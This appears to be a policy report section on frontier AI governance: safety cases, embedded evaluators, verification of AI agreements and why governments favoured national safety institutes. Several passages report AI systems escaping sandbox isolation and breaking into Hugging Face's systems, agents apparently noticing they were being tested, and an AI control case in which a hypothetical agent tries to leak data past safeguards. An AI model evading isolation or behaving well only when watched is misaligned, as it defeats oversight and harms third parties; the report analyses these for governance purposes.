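The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI went further than the accord would. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This requirement would apply earlier than the Venice scientists' proposal, which made safety cases compulsory only before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a review that a model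 must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI conducts these reviews itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They work within an agreed scope, under rules on conflicts of interest and settling disputes. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

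These assessors probably see more than most AI safety institutes do, and their right to publish gives them some influence that an auditor reporting only to a company's board would lack. But they cannot stop a release. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank examiner represents a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does, and the bank cannot make the examiner leave. METR's head, Beth Barnes, had said after Seoul that international agreement on red lines was "vital", which having assessors inside two American companies does not provide.

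In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the institutions that evaluate models before release and to support independent assessment.

### Is testing enough?

The Venice scientists rejected testing as a sufficient basis for assurance, and simple statistics supports them. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of failing on any one task. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we want to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

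*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

The English set in the network's second joint exercise contained 699 prompts. A model that answered all of them acceptably could still have a failure rate of up to 3/699, or about 0.43%. At that rate, it would give more than 4,000 unacceptable answers to a million similar requests. To support a claim of one failure in a million, testers would need about three million acceptable answers with no failures.

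The calculation also assumes, in testing's favour, that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Some agents in the 2025 exercise appeared to notice that they were in a simulation. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass all three million tests and still behave badly in real use.

Testing itself can cause harm. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to target it, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A safety case written just before release would have come too late to prevent this, which is a good reason to require one for training and testing too.

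The scientists' claim has limits, though. Tests can show that a model is dangerous, as OpenAI's did with Astra, and they can give reasonable assurance that a weak model is safe. A model that repeatedly fails at simple hacking puzzles, even with expert help, is unlikely to bring down a power grid. The scientists accepted this for models below the early-warning thresholds, but testing is least adequate for models above them.

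Aviation has the same problem with rare failures. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to happen less than about once per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore also argue from the design. They know how often each part fails and can show that several independent parts would have to fail together for a catastrophe to happen. AI developers cannot yet do this, because training produces a model whose inner workings they only partly understand.

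### Can anyone write a high-confidence safety case?

The main objection to the Venice framework is that the scientists asked for a document nobody knows how to write. OpenAI supports safety cases but calls them an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

One reply is that this is a reason not to build or release such models. If a company cannot show that a bridge will stand, nobody thinks it should be allowed to open the bridge anyway. This fits with putting the burden of proof on developers, but it would turn the safety assurance framework into a ban on every model above the thresholds until the science improves. The scientists never described it that way. They admitted that the necessary science did not exist and asked for research to begin quickly,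 but they did not say what should happen to models built in the meantime.

Another reply is that developers can start with easier cases. Researchers at the UK institute have worked on these with colleagues elsewhere. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, finds tasks that represent each one, and shows that the model fails at those tasks under suitable conditions. The argument is only as good as the list and the effort put into the tests, but a reviewer can see and challenge both.

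That argument fails once a model can do the tasks. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this situation using a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive information. Experts build models that try to leak data in a setting that resembles the real one, and measure how often the company's safeguards stop them. If the safeguards hold, the developer can argue that they would also stop the agent. This assumes that the experts are at least as good as the agent at getting round the safeguards, which seems reasonable for today's weaker agents but doubtful for the systems that most worried the Venice scientists.

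Safety engineers at the University of York offer a different answer in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). They think established principles of safety engineering, such as matching effort to risk and considering the setting in which people use a system, can apply to frontier models as well as to simpler AI. This is most convincing when the setting is narrow. A hospital could probably write a useful case for a model that only summarises patients' notes for doctors. It is much harder to describe the setting of a model that millions of people use for whatever they like.

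An imperfect safety case may also reassure people who should be worried. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the British government, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the key dangers and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". AI companies have strong commercial reasons to assume the same about their systems.

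Governments need not wait for perfect safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes the usual practice, in which the developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and the people making the decision see both the case and the review. A government could adopt that procedure now and require the reviewer to list every claim that lacks good evidence. It would not get the high confidence that the Venice scientists wanted, but it would know which poorly supported claims it was accepting.

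The network could help by agreeing on what such a case should contain, and it could start from the British research. Its members have not yet agreed. The template for cyberattacks begins with a risk model, and in February 2026 the members still listed the use of risk models among their open questions.

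## Has anyone built independent international verification?

No one has built it yet. Researchers have designed most of the methods the Venice scientists named and tried a few of them, but no state uses them to check another state's claims about AI. The network has worked on one part of the problem, how to get the same result from the same test. Funding for independent research also looks tiny compared with the sums the scientists had in mind.

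### Three kinds of claim

"Verification" covers three tasks. An outsider may want to repeat a test that a developer says its model passed, or to confirm that a promised safeguard is in place. A government may want to know what another state has trained.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier, reports that Heron copied itself in one of ten attempts. An institute in country B runs the same test with the same settings and gets the same result. Such agreement is useful, and the network's joint exercises were meant to make it possible. But country B still doesn't know whether it received the same model that the developer sells, whether the filter that blocks dangerous requests is still switched on, or whether the developer has secretly trained a stronger model.

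The joint exercises did not check anyone's claims. In the first two, members used models that anyone can download, so there was no doubt about which model they had.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem of verifying what another state has trained into declared and undeclared computing. Inspectors need to know that the state has described its declared work truthfully and that the resulting models have the properties the rules require. They also need to know that the declared data centres are doing no other work and that the state has no undeclared data centres.

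Most of this research is about computing power, with little on safety cases. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous AI on the basis of internationally approved safety cases, but the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for them to work out how states would check one. They therefore study limits on the amount of computing used in training. Even a perfect way to measure computing would do only part of what the Venice scientists had in mind.

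### Audits and confidential tests

Independent audits are the most familiar of the methods that IDAIS suggested. To check a safeguard such as a filter, an auditor could take a random sample of requests from a developer's records, see whether the filter blocked the dangerous ones, and ask the engineers which people can switch it off. This can show that the safeguard was working while the auditor was there, but it exposes a lot of internal information to the auditor. Such audits are possible now, and OpenAI and Anthropic already have outside assessors in their companies. However, a foreign government may not trust assessors chosen by the company, which may not want to admit the government's own.

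A technique called confidential computing could reduce this problem for tests. The developer supplies its model in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with its questions. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test. Security features in the chip are meant to ensure that only this program can read the model and the questions, and the chip then signs the result. This keeps the model secret from the evaluator and prevents the developer from training the model to answer the questions. If the result is just "pass" or "fail", very little else can leak.

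Baker and colleagues report that the UK institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot is probably the nearest thing to the verification of test results that the Venice scientists wanted. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions. A signed result also applies only to the model the developer supplied, so the evaluator would need a way to confirm that customers are using the same one.

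Staff can reveal things that no test would find. States could protect and reward employees who report violations, or let inspectors interview them about a narrow list of agreed subjects. Neither measure requires new technology, and the many people involved in a large secret training run would all have to keep quiet. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or frightened they are, which is hard to estimate in advance for any country.

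### Tamper-evident logs

Software logs rely on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing one character of a file produces a completely different code, and nobody can practically work out the file from the code. If a developer gives an inspector the hash of a record, the developer cannot secretly change the record later, because the hashes would no longer match.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype for recording how a model was trained. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and the training settings to a platform, which runs the training and produces a signed list of what went in and what came out. Anyone with the list can later check the signatures and hashes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to what happens after training. Its prototype collects events from a model's later modification, release and monitoring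 in a single tamper-evident record. Such a record could help confirm a safeguard by showing whether a company changed its filter after the auditors left. Protecting sensitive entries and letting many organisations write to the same record remain open problems.

A log of this kind proves that nobody has changed an entry since it was made, but not that the entry was true or that the company logged everything. In the training prototype, the inspector has to trust the platform, and in a dispute between states, the state under inspection might own it.

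Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way round this. They would put a device on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world:

1. The device calculates a hash of each piece of data that enters or leaves, and sends the inspector only the hashes.
2. The data centre's owner receives a copy of everything sent to the inspector, and can confirm that it contains nothing else.
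3. The owner stores the original data.
4. Later, the inspector chooses some hashes at random. The owner must produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers rerun the work and check that it gives the declared result.

The inspector does not have to check much. If the owner has lied about one record in a thousand, and the inspector chooses 3,200 records at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is

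1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96.

This is true whether the data centre handled a million records or a billion. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not stop the owner from doing that work inside. It relies on someone guarding the building against hidden connections, and on computers closely reproducing an AI model's output, which they don't always do. The design is detailed, but nobody has built the device yet.

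### Chips and sensors

Mechanisms built into chips could reveal the most. The chip would first check that it was running only approved basic software. That software would record which model, data and code the chip used, and sign the record with a secret key that the chip's owner could not read. It could also count the chip's operations, so an inspector could compare the total with a declared training run.

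Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Physical space on the chip is not the main obstacle. One design Ansari describes would add 10,000 small security blocks to a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The H100 can already count its own operations, but its engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat.

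Security is much harder. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Companies usually cannot repair such a flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Either China would also have to trust chips designed in America, or the United States would have to trust chips designed in China. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop these mechanisms, followed by another 4 years before enough chips have them. If companies had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the mechanisms would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

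Inspectors could instead attach sensors to existing chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a sensor to the power cable of a single AI chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program learned from these recordings to flag any current that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was secretly training a model, even when Kimpson had disguised the training.

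This is an impressive laboratory result, but it came from one chip and a small model, and the method fails if the first recording is incomplete or falsified. False alarms could also be a problem. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, so inspectors would need some way to combine the readings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied how much computing had happened instead of what kind. They found that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly, but that giving the inspector further access helps considerably.

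| Method | What it can show | What it may expose | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | A safeguard was in place when the auditor checked | Internal records and staff knowledge | In use, but with auditors the company accepts |
| Confidential test | The supplied model got this result | Very little, if the chip is secure | Pilot |
| Software log | Nobody has altered the record | Training data and methods, unless hidden by hashes | Prototypes |
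| Device on data-centre cables | Declared work matches the traffic | Hashes, plus data checked in a secure facility | Design |
| Chip mechanism | What the chip ran, and how much | Potentially everything on the chip | Years of development |
| Power sensor | The chip is doing unfamiliar work | Patterns of activity | Laboratory test on one chip |
| Staff reports and interviews | Possible violations of any kind | Whatever staff choose or happen to say | Available now |

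### Where is the money?

The Venice scientists' draft set a target for their research funds of a third of AI research and development spending. The final text changed this to "a significant fraction". The OECD's *Measuring AI investment*, which gives yearly estimates, puts AI research and development in the United States at about €90 billion. A third of that would be €30 billion, and even 1%, which few people would call significant, would be €900 million. The worldwide figures would be higher, because these cover only the United States.

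For comparison, if Britain's institute spent its £50 million a year (about $65 million) and each of the network's nine other members spent $10 million, the total would be

$65 million + 9 × $10 million = $155 million,

or roughly €145 million. That is about 0.16% of the American research figure. The members would have to spend about 200 times as much to reach the draft target, and most of what they do spend goes on testing models and writing guidance, so the share for verification research must be much smaller.

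The Alignment Project, which the UK institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million, is one of the closest things to a joint international fund. Its backers included Canada's institute, Amazon, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. It pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to keep them under control. This fits the safety half of the Venice request better than the verification half. The initial sum was about €17 million, or 0.02% of €90 billion. A third of €90 billion would be more than 1,700 times that sum.

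The comparison is slightly unfair, because much of the AI research budget pays for expensive training runs, while some verification research is cheap. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. If that means four engineers for six months at an assumed salary of $200,000 a year each, the bill is $400,000, or 4% of a typical institute's annual budget, so a single member of the network could pay for it. Putting such devices in every large data centre would cost far more, but that decision can wait until somebody has built one and other people have tried to defeat it.

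### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has done the most to bring Chinese and Western researchers together on what to study. In April 2025 it held a meeting that produced the first Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

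All four conveners of the Venice meeting sat on its steering committee, as did Xue Lan. The contributors included employees of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and a Chinese government research academy, as well as staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, the EU's AI Office and the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. China is outside the network, so this is one of the few places where people from several of the network's members work on these questions with Chinese colleagues. They took part as individuals and did not commit their governments to anything.

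Both editions have a section called "verification", but it covers something narrower than the Venice proposal. Casper and Mindermann define verification as showing that a system meets its specification, meaning that the developer built what it meant to build. A developer could do this on its own.

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus discusses checks between states in its section on hardware. Casper and Mindermann call chip mechanisms an area of mutual interest because they could let companies "or even state actors" prove that they are keeping their commitments without revealing trade secrets. They also want outside evaluators to have secure access to models, and note that the methods for this are further advanced than their use. It is encouraging that staff at Chinese and American companies agree on these points, but the Singapore Consensus is a list of priorities and provides no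 funding. It also warns that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety work.

### Too intrusive?

A government might reasonably refuse to let a rival's inspectors near its most valuable computers. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, accept that a monitoring device could contain hidden features for spying or sabotage. They also warn that verification could slow innovation and concentrate information and power. Some chip designs go beyond monitoring and would stop a chip from working without permission. A hostile government could use this control as a weapon.

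Their answer is to make the devices simple, publish the designs, and let both sides take apart a random sample. Nuclear inspectors have worked in sensitive places for decades with escorts from the host country. States could also limit inspections to operations that use thousands of AI chips for months, which would exempt most companies and universities. They could also require several parties to approve any shutdown.

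These precautions reduce the risk but do not remove the trade-off between proof and secrecy. A power sensor reveals little about a company's models but also proves little about them. Chip mechanisms could prove much more, but would also expose much more if they failed. The design by Cankaya and colleagues is attractive because it is meant to avoid this trade-off by giving the inspector only hashes until there is something to check. It still requires foreign equipment on every cable of a data centre, and a government that regards AI as a military asset may find that unacceptable however good the cryptography is.

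### Too easy to evade?

The more serious technical objection concerns undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding them is the weakest part of any agreement based on controlling AI chips. Public information links about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the remaining 4.5 million probably have traceable owners too, but perhaps a million do not. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide it, but smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing, smaller sites will be enough to break an agreement.

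The usual reply is that states can combine several imperfect methods. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: chip features, devices on data cables, analogue sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation (an invented figure), the chance that all six would miss it would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. But sensors and cable devices in declared data centres cannot detect anything in a hidden one. If only three layers work against a hidden site, the chance of missing it rises to 0.5³, or 12.5%, and it is higher still if all three can fail for the same reason, such as one well-kept secret.

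A better reply is that hidden sites need chips. Very few companies make the most advanced ones, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce them. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, a cheating state would have to rely on chips it had hidden before the agreement began, which would gradually become outdated. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is technically feasible today, though they did not study whether governments would accept it.

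How much evasion matters also depends on what states agree. The Venice scientists wanted to verify declarations of "significant" training runs. If that means only the very largest, a state would struggle to hide the data centre, and the methods need only be good enough to make cheating not worth the risk. If it means any run that could produce a dangerous model, the size of run that counts will keep falling. Ansari adds that chip production may not stay so concentrated, and that governments may be able to use this concentration for only about as long as it takes to develop the chip mechanisms. If governments wait for a treaty before paying for the research, the methods could therefore arrive too late to enforce it.

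## Why did governments keep to national institutes?

Governments settled on national institutes between November 2023 and May 2024, before the Venice scientists published their proposal for an international emergency body in September 2024, so they never had to choose between the two. No public record shows a government considering the proposal afterwards. But Britain's prime minister had considered a global body of his own more than a year before the scientists' proposal, and dropped it.

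### The watchdog that Britain dropped

Rishi Sunak went to Washington in June 2023 with a three-part plan, according to the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*. He wanted to host a summit on AI, create a global watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and start an international research body under CERN, the European physics laboratory. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* reported that he hoped to put the watchdog in London. Critics doubted that Britain still had enough influence to do this after leaving the EU. American and EU officials had met without Britain in Sweden the month before to discuss rules for AI.

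Only the summit took place. As it approached, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, was saying "We're not making laws. We're not making treaties", TechHQ's *To summit up* reported. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that governments would not agree on a new regulatory framework at Bletchley. It said the summit and the new British institute could still succeed if they gave countries a shared understanding of the main risks.

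The British government does not seem to have explained why it gave up the watchdog. The closest thing to an explanation is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), which records what Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official in the science department, told MPs six days after the summit. Clifford said that in the summer his team would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. So the government had considered an international body, but the people preparing the summit lowered their aims within a few months of Sunak's trip.

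### Did the Venice statement influence the network?

Governments wrote the Seoul Statement of Intent before the Venice meeting and the network's first documents after it. If the meeting influenced those first documents, they should contain an idea that is in the Venice statement but not in anything governments had published before it.

| Subject in the Venice statement | Before Venice | Network's texts, November 2024 | Movement |
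|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Monitoring of incidents was a possible step at Seoul | Absent | Away from Venice |
| Authorities with powers | Leaders at Seoul supported "supervisory bodies" | Members are "technical organisations" | Away from Venice |
| Risk thresholds | Ministers at Seoul promised to work on them | One criterion that assessors might use | Away from Venice |
| Checks after release | In Britain's founding paper | In the joint statement on risk | None |
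| Problems when AI systems interact | Not in the Seoul Statement of Intent | In the joint statement on risk | Possibly towards Venice |
| Contingency plan, tripwires, checks between states | Not in the Seoul Statement of Intent | Absent | None |

In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which the Australian government published, leaders supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes and other institutions, including "supervisory bodies". The phrase is not a commitment, but it left room for national authorities of the kind the scientists asked for in September. The network's members did not use it in November.

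Where the scientists' proposals resemble the governments' plans, as with checks after release, the scientists may have borrowed from the governments rather than influenced them. In its founding paper for the institute, in November 2023, the UK government had already planned to test for social harms before and after release, with the help of incident reports. It had also suggested a process for companies to disclose information about their systems to bodies responsible for public safety, and hoped that evaluations would work as an "early warning system".

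Researchers had for years been studying the problems that arise when AI systems interact, so members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes did not need the Venice statement to think of them. In the joint statement on risk, the network traced its work to the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul, and its mission statement cites only Seoul.

One weakness of this test is that members had just 66 days between the release of the Venice statement and their own. American officials had already announced that the meeting in San Francisco would settle the network's priorities. Ten governments could hardly have agreed on a new emergency system in that time, so their silence in November does not show that they disliked the idea. They have adopted none of the emergency measures in the two years since, which is better evidence of their views.

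Several people could have carried ideas from one group to the other. Yoshua Bengio sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the UK institute, alongside the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute also housed the secretariat for the international scientific report that he chaired. But governments had agreed that the report would make no policy recommendations, so it could not recommend the Venice proposals. Kwok-Yan Lam had a closer connection, since he signed the Venice statement while directing Singapore's institute, a member of the network. But the work that Singapore then led in the network was on testing, not emergencies.

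Oliver Guest and Fynn Heide, one of the organisers of IDAIS, had written the guide to unofficial dialogues. Two months after Venice, Guest was advising the network. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) recommended that members share their definitions of an AI incident and some of their test results, and set up a small secretariat and joint funding. They thought members should leave aside the question of how much risk is acceptable. Their proposals went further than what the members agreed to, but were much more limited than a body that ensures states adopt emergency measures.

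Officials did take unofficial talks seriously. Clifford told MPs that he had done "some track 2 work" with China while preparing for Bletchley, though this was in the summer of 2023, before the first IDAIS meeting. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, says that unofficial dialogues on subjects including model registration informed later official negotiations. They may have informed other negotiations, but registration does not appear in the network's founding texts.

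There is no evidence that the Venice statement influenced the network. Private conversations may have affected individual officials, but the members' agreements show no sign of this.

### Stated and inferred reasons

Officials have given some reasons for relying on national institutes. Analysts have inferred others from how governments behaved.

| Reason | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|
| Speed | Stated by British officials |
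| Low cost | Inferred |
| Secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats | Stated by the British government |
| Fear of losing companies' cooperation | Inferred by analysts, though officials described how fragile the access was |
| Reluctance to regulate at home | Stated by British officials, inferred for the United States |
| Unsettled science | Stated by British officials |
| Commercial and strategic rivalry | Mostly inferred by analysts |
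| Opposition to international control of AI | Stated by American officials since 2025 |

Most of the official statements are British, because Britain acted first and its MPs asked questions. The other founding members may have had different reasons. Kenya, for example, might have joined mainly for access to expertise it could not afford alone.

### Speed and cost

In November 2023 Clifford expected that within a year companies would release models that had cost 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 reportedly cost about $60 million to train, so the new models would cost about $600 million to $6 billion. He said that not even the developers could predict what such models would be able to do. He was wary of relying on the UN's new advisory body because "these things traditionally take a long time".

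The IAEA's history supports his point. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and its statute came into force in July 1957. If Sunak's watchdog had taken equally long from June 2023, it would have opened in January 2027. The British taskforce took four months to build a team that could evaluate models.

Low cost is a weaker explanation. The British government presented its spending as a strength, and Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it had set aside £100 million for that financial year and the next. Ten institutes that each develop the same test also spend more than one institute that develops it for all of them, and CSIS listed the savings from sharing such work among the reasons for having a network. National institutes do, however, avoid arguments about who pays for a shared one.

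Governments started with institutes because they needed to move quickly, but they could have opened talks on an international body at the same time. The best defence is that they had too few people to do both. CSIS described a small community of officials with real expertise in AI, whose time the G7, the UN, the OECD and others were already competing for. That was a good reason in 2023, but it is less convincing now, since the institutes have had three years to hire and train staff and even a slow negotiation that began at Bletchley could be nearly finished.

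### Secret knowledge

When Sunak announced the institute, he said, "Only governments can properly assess the risks to national security", as Tech Monitor reported. An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to know which steps are difficult, which is dangerous knowledge in itself. Clifford told MPs that companies did not have that knowledge. According to a version of the founding paper's argument published by the UK Parliament, such tests could also have legal consequences for private organisations, presumably because some of the work might be illegal for them.

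The American government organised its own testing in a similar way. Just before the San Francisco meeting, it created a taskforce on AI and national security, which the US centre would chair. TIME reported that the members came from the departments of defence, energy, homeland security and health.

Secrecy is a good reason for governments to do this testing themselves and to keep some of it within one country. Adan and colleagues suggest that members share their methods for testing national security risks only with countries they already exchange intelligence with. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, but the network's other six members do not belong to it.

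Secrecy is a poor reason for having no emergency plan. A government can warn its neighbours that a model has escaped without telling them how it tests for biological weapons. The warning might reveal what the model can do, but states have dealt with a similar problem before. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, they adopted a convention that requires them to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. They reached this agreement despite the need for secrecy by making the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

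### Access that companies could withdraw

Governments had long had ways to talk to each other about dangerous technology, but Clifford told TIME that until 2023 they had none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. At Bletchley nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. Clifford admitted to MPs that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

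The details also had to satisfy the companies. The UK institute was negotiating separate agreements with three of them, which Clifford called "hugely complex" because they involved trade secrets and security. The institute did not ask for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies agreed not to use the testers' questions in future versions of their models, because the questions might contain sensitive information.

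Adan and colleagues infer that companies might be less willing to sign such agreements if they knew the results would go to other governments. CSIS adds that the law may prevent institutes from sharing sensitive information about models. If the UK institute had promised to share everything it found with nine partners, fewer companies might have signed agreements with it, leaving it with less to share. This explanation is plausible, but no official is known to have rejected an obligation for this reason.

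The argument is also partly circular, because the institutes depended on the companies' goodwill only while governments left testing voluntary. Some of the companies might have accepted mandatory testing. At the network's first meeting, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported it for advanced systems but urged governments to be careful in how they introduced it.

But legislation would have come too late for the models of 2024. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Voluntary agreements were probably the only way to test any models in the meantime, but they did not prevent governments from starting work on a law.

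### Reluctance to regulate at home

The MPs who questioned Mian and Clifford had recommended a short, focused AI bill. The day before the hearing, the government had announced its plans for new laws, which did not include one. Mian said ministers had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. Clifford thought that AI mostly made familiar problems larger, so regulators needed new skills more than new powers. He made an exception for general-purpose models, which he left to the institute, though it had no legal powers.

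The Venice proposals were difficult for Britain to adopt because its government had decided against new powers at home and so could not offer them to an international body.

The United States' motive has to be inferred. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that it has no incentive to bind its AI companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them itself if it wants to. CSIS, which saw the network as useful to American industry, advised the United States to lead it because the practices its members agreed on would mostly affect American companies. Membership would also give American officials direct contact with the EU's AI Office, which was then preparing its code of practice. Microsoft paid for the CSIS study, which is a reason to be careful with the study's advice but also makes the study a fairly good guide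 to what an American company might have liked about the network.

Reluctance to regulate does not explain every member's choice. President Biden's government required US developers to report their largest training runs, but it promoted a network that imposed no international obligations. If it objected to obligations, it must have objected only to international ones. The EU was also willing to regulate, and it still did not get a stronger network.

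The network's decision rules may explain this. CSIS noted that by default members either acted by consensus or opted in to particular projects. Consensus limited the network to what its most reluctant member would accept. But opting in would have allowed the EU and a few others to promise each other prompt warnings about incidents while the rest stayed out. None of them is known to have proposed this.

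### Unsettled science

The UK government wrote in its founding paper that the "first step" was to better understand the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, which would then inform regulation. The evidence was thin. Mian acknowledged that much of the research the taskforce presented at Bletchley had not been peer reviewed.

Governments also lacked a common vocabulary. The Atlantic Council (2024) found no agreement on the difference between a "frontier", an "advanced" and a "general purpose" model, or on what counts as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. If a treaty required states to report incidents involving frontier models, a government could avoid reporting an incident by arguing that the model was merely "advanced".

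The Venice scientists agreed that the science was immature, but they saw this as a reason for states to prepare, since nobody could say when the dangerous systems would arrive or how to control them. This is clearly right for some of their proposals. Two governments can exchange telephone numbers, or decide which of them takes charge if a model from one country causes damage in the other, without a theory of machine learning.

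Tripwires and early-warning thresholds are harder, because someone has to choose a test and a score, and a badly chosen figure could be difficult to change once it is in a treaty. Treaties usually solve this by leaving such figures out of the main text and letting members revise them. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, governments can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. IDAIS similarly asked experts and authorities to update their list of practices regularly. Immature science therefore justifies writing flexible rules and delaying only those that depend on measurement.

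### Rivalry

Before the Venice meeting, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) identified three obstacles to international cooperation on AI in *International Affairs*: states compete over AI, existing international institutions work badly, and governments disagree about priorities. Wilkinson and colleagues reached much the same view two years later. They put private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected China's AI investment to grow by 48% to $98 billion in 2025. They think each country fears that the other will gain an advantage from superintelligent AI that it cannot match.

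American politicians spoke openly about this rivalry when the network began its work. In a message recorded for the first meeting, Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate, said the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road". The day before, a commission that advises Congress on China had proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task.

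Rivalry between the United States and China explains well why they did not set up a body together. It explains less well why ten friendly governments promised each other so little. These governments are also commercial competitors, and Adan and colleagues expected institutes to withhold details of a model's design, or methods for getting the most out of it, that could help a foreign company. But reporting an incident would rarely require such details.

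A stronger version of the argument is that strict rules among the members would slow down their companies while Chinese ones carried on. This could well be true of a rule that forbids a release until experts approve a safety case, but not of a contingency plan, which places almost no burden on a developer until something goes wrong. Rivalry is therefore a much better explanation for the missing safety assurance framework than for the missing emergency measures.

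### The American turn since 2025

The network was largely an American project at first, but after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his government became openly hostile to international control of AI.

At the Paris summit that February, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the White House complained that many international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation, and told American officials to use such bodies to argue for a different approach. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration was just as wary of rules at home, and in December Trump signed an order meant to stop individual states from regulating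 AI.

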